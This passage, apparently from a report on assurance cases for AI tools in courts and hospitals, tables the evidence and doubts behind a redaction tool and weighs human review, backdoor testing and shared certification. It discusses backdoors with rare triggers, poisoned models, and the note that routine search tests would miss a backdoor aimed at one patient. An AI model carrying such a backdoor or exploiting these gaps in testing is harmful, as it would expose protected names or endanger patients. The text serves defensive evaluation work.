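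The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, recommends that the claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. The court might claim that version 4 of the redaction tool, running the listed files, is acceptable for its published judgments and leaves at most one name in 1,000 visible. The claim could exclude judgments involving a child, a protected witness or a sexual offence, which staff would read in full.

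| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court is running the files it tested | Checksums for the weights, tokeniser and configuration | The publisher may have tampered with the originals | Any change to a file, or news of a compromise at the publisher |
| The tool misses at most 0.1% of names in ordinary judgments | No misses among 3,000 randomly chosen names | Names in one judgment may fail together | A missed name in a published judgment, a new document format or a new type of case |
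| A fault in one model won't expose a name by itself | A name finder of separate origin, and a search for the names in the case record | Both may miss a rare name, and relatives may not be in the case record | Replacement of either model, or evidence that they share a base |
| No known trigger makes the tool miss names | A test that inserts each rare word into sample judgments | Triggers of several words, and new kinds of attack | A better scanner, or a new published attack on similar models |
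| The model won't reveal the names it learned from | A privacy audit, and limits on who can copy the model | A better attack may succeed | A plan to share the model, or further training on new files |
| Staff can correct a mistake quickly | A timed exercise in withdrawing a judgment and restoring the previous version | Others may already have copied the judgment | A slow response to a real error, or a change of staff or supplier |

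Several rows may fail for the same reason. For example, both name finders may struggle with surnames from one language, and the accuracy test may contain too few of those names to reveal the problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering common causes. The court can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both tools miss a name unless it has tested them on the same names and counted how often they fail together.

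*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the assumptions behind each doubt and the reasons for dismissing any doubt that is dismissed. A court might dismiss the risk of planted triggers because only judges write its judgments, even though judges quote other people. If the court later uses the tool on statements from the parties, the recorded reason would show that it needs to reassess the risk.

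*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubts" for doubts about a tool's surroundings rather than its tests, and suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to manage them. *E-LENS* (2025) adds that developers need to keep updating the case as data and performance change. The last row of the table follows advice from the Illinois ARDC, which tells law firms to check before deployment that they can restore their systems quickly.

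### Why reviewers notice wrong results more than missing ones

Human review can catch mistakes that the other checks miss, but how well it works depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose the redaction program highlights the names it has found and asks a clerk to confirm them. The clerk will probably notice a drug name highlighted by mistake. A surname the program missed isn't highlighted, so a clerk who checks only the highlights won't see it.

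Clerks who read whole judgments would catch more of the missed names. If a judgment contains ten names on average, 350,000 names correspond to 35,000 judgments. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 5,800 hours a year, or three to four full-time staff. If the clerks caught 90% of the missed names, the upper bound would fall from 350 exposures to 35. The court can measure the clerks' catch rate by leaving some invented names unredacted in the review queue and counting how many they find, provided it removes all the invented names before publication.

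The difference is greater for search, where a reviewer never sees the notes that the tool missed. The same applies to an assistant that drafts medication changes. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend that a clinician approve such changes before the software makes them. The clinician can then reject a wrong drug, but may have no proposal to review if the assistant overlooks a necessary one.

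Agencies can test for missing results by checking that a search returns records they already know about. A hospital could take 200 patients with a recorded allergy, search each patient's notes for allergies and count how often the relevant note appears. Repeating the test after every change to the model or index would catch a general decline in search results, but not a backdoor aimed at one patient.

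### A staged check, and who could carry it out

Goh and colleagues also propose a two-stage check for language models in hospitals. In the first stage, developers document where the training data came from, and the hospital's IT security team verifies the documents. In the second, the security team checks the model's origin and tests it for backdoors, while a clinical committee evaluates its medical performance and reasoning. More senior staff investigate a model that fails instead of simply rejecting it, because a failure after earlier passes may be a sign of a sophisticated attack. Models that pass start with a narrow, clearly defined task.

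The proposal assigns each check to someone, so people are less likely to assume that someone else has done it. Investigating failures is also sensible, because a hospital that quietly switches to another model may destroy evidence that other hospitals need. But the proposal sets no pass marks, so a hospital could complete every step without knowing how many errors to expect. The first stage also depends on documents that the publisher of a free embedding model may never have written.

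Goh and colleagues suggest that tests of multi-step clinical reasoning are more likely than simple medical questions to expose a poisoned model. This is plausible for a model with false medical facts in its weights, because a wrong fact may spoil a longer argument. It is much less plausible for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the model could reason normally throughout the test. Goh and colleagues present their framework as a concept that still needs validation in real hospitals, so there is no evidence yet that it catches more attacks than existing practice.

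The strongest practical objection is that small courts and hospitals lack the staff to test models before deployment. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet outside data and pre-trained models, and recommend a dedicated testing team or a certification body. A national body could test one fixed version of a model, publish its checksums and results, and repeat the tests when new attacks appear. Agencies would then share the cost of testing, but this would also encourage many of them to use the same model, so a backdoor the body missed would affect them all.

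Central testing can't replace a local accuracy test, because documents differ between places. Suppose a small court handles 5,000 names a year in 500 judgments. A 3,000-name test would use more than half of its annual output, and a perfect score on 500 names would still allow a miss rate of 0.6%, or 30 exposed names a year. But staff could read all 500 judgments in about 83 hours at ten minutes each, so this court may not need to rely on the tool. A small hospital with hundreds of thousands of notes can't read them all by hand, so it would benefit much more from shared testing.
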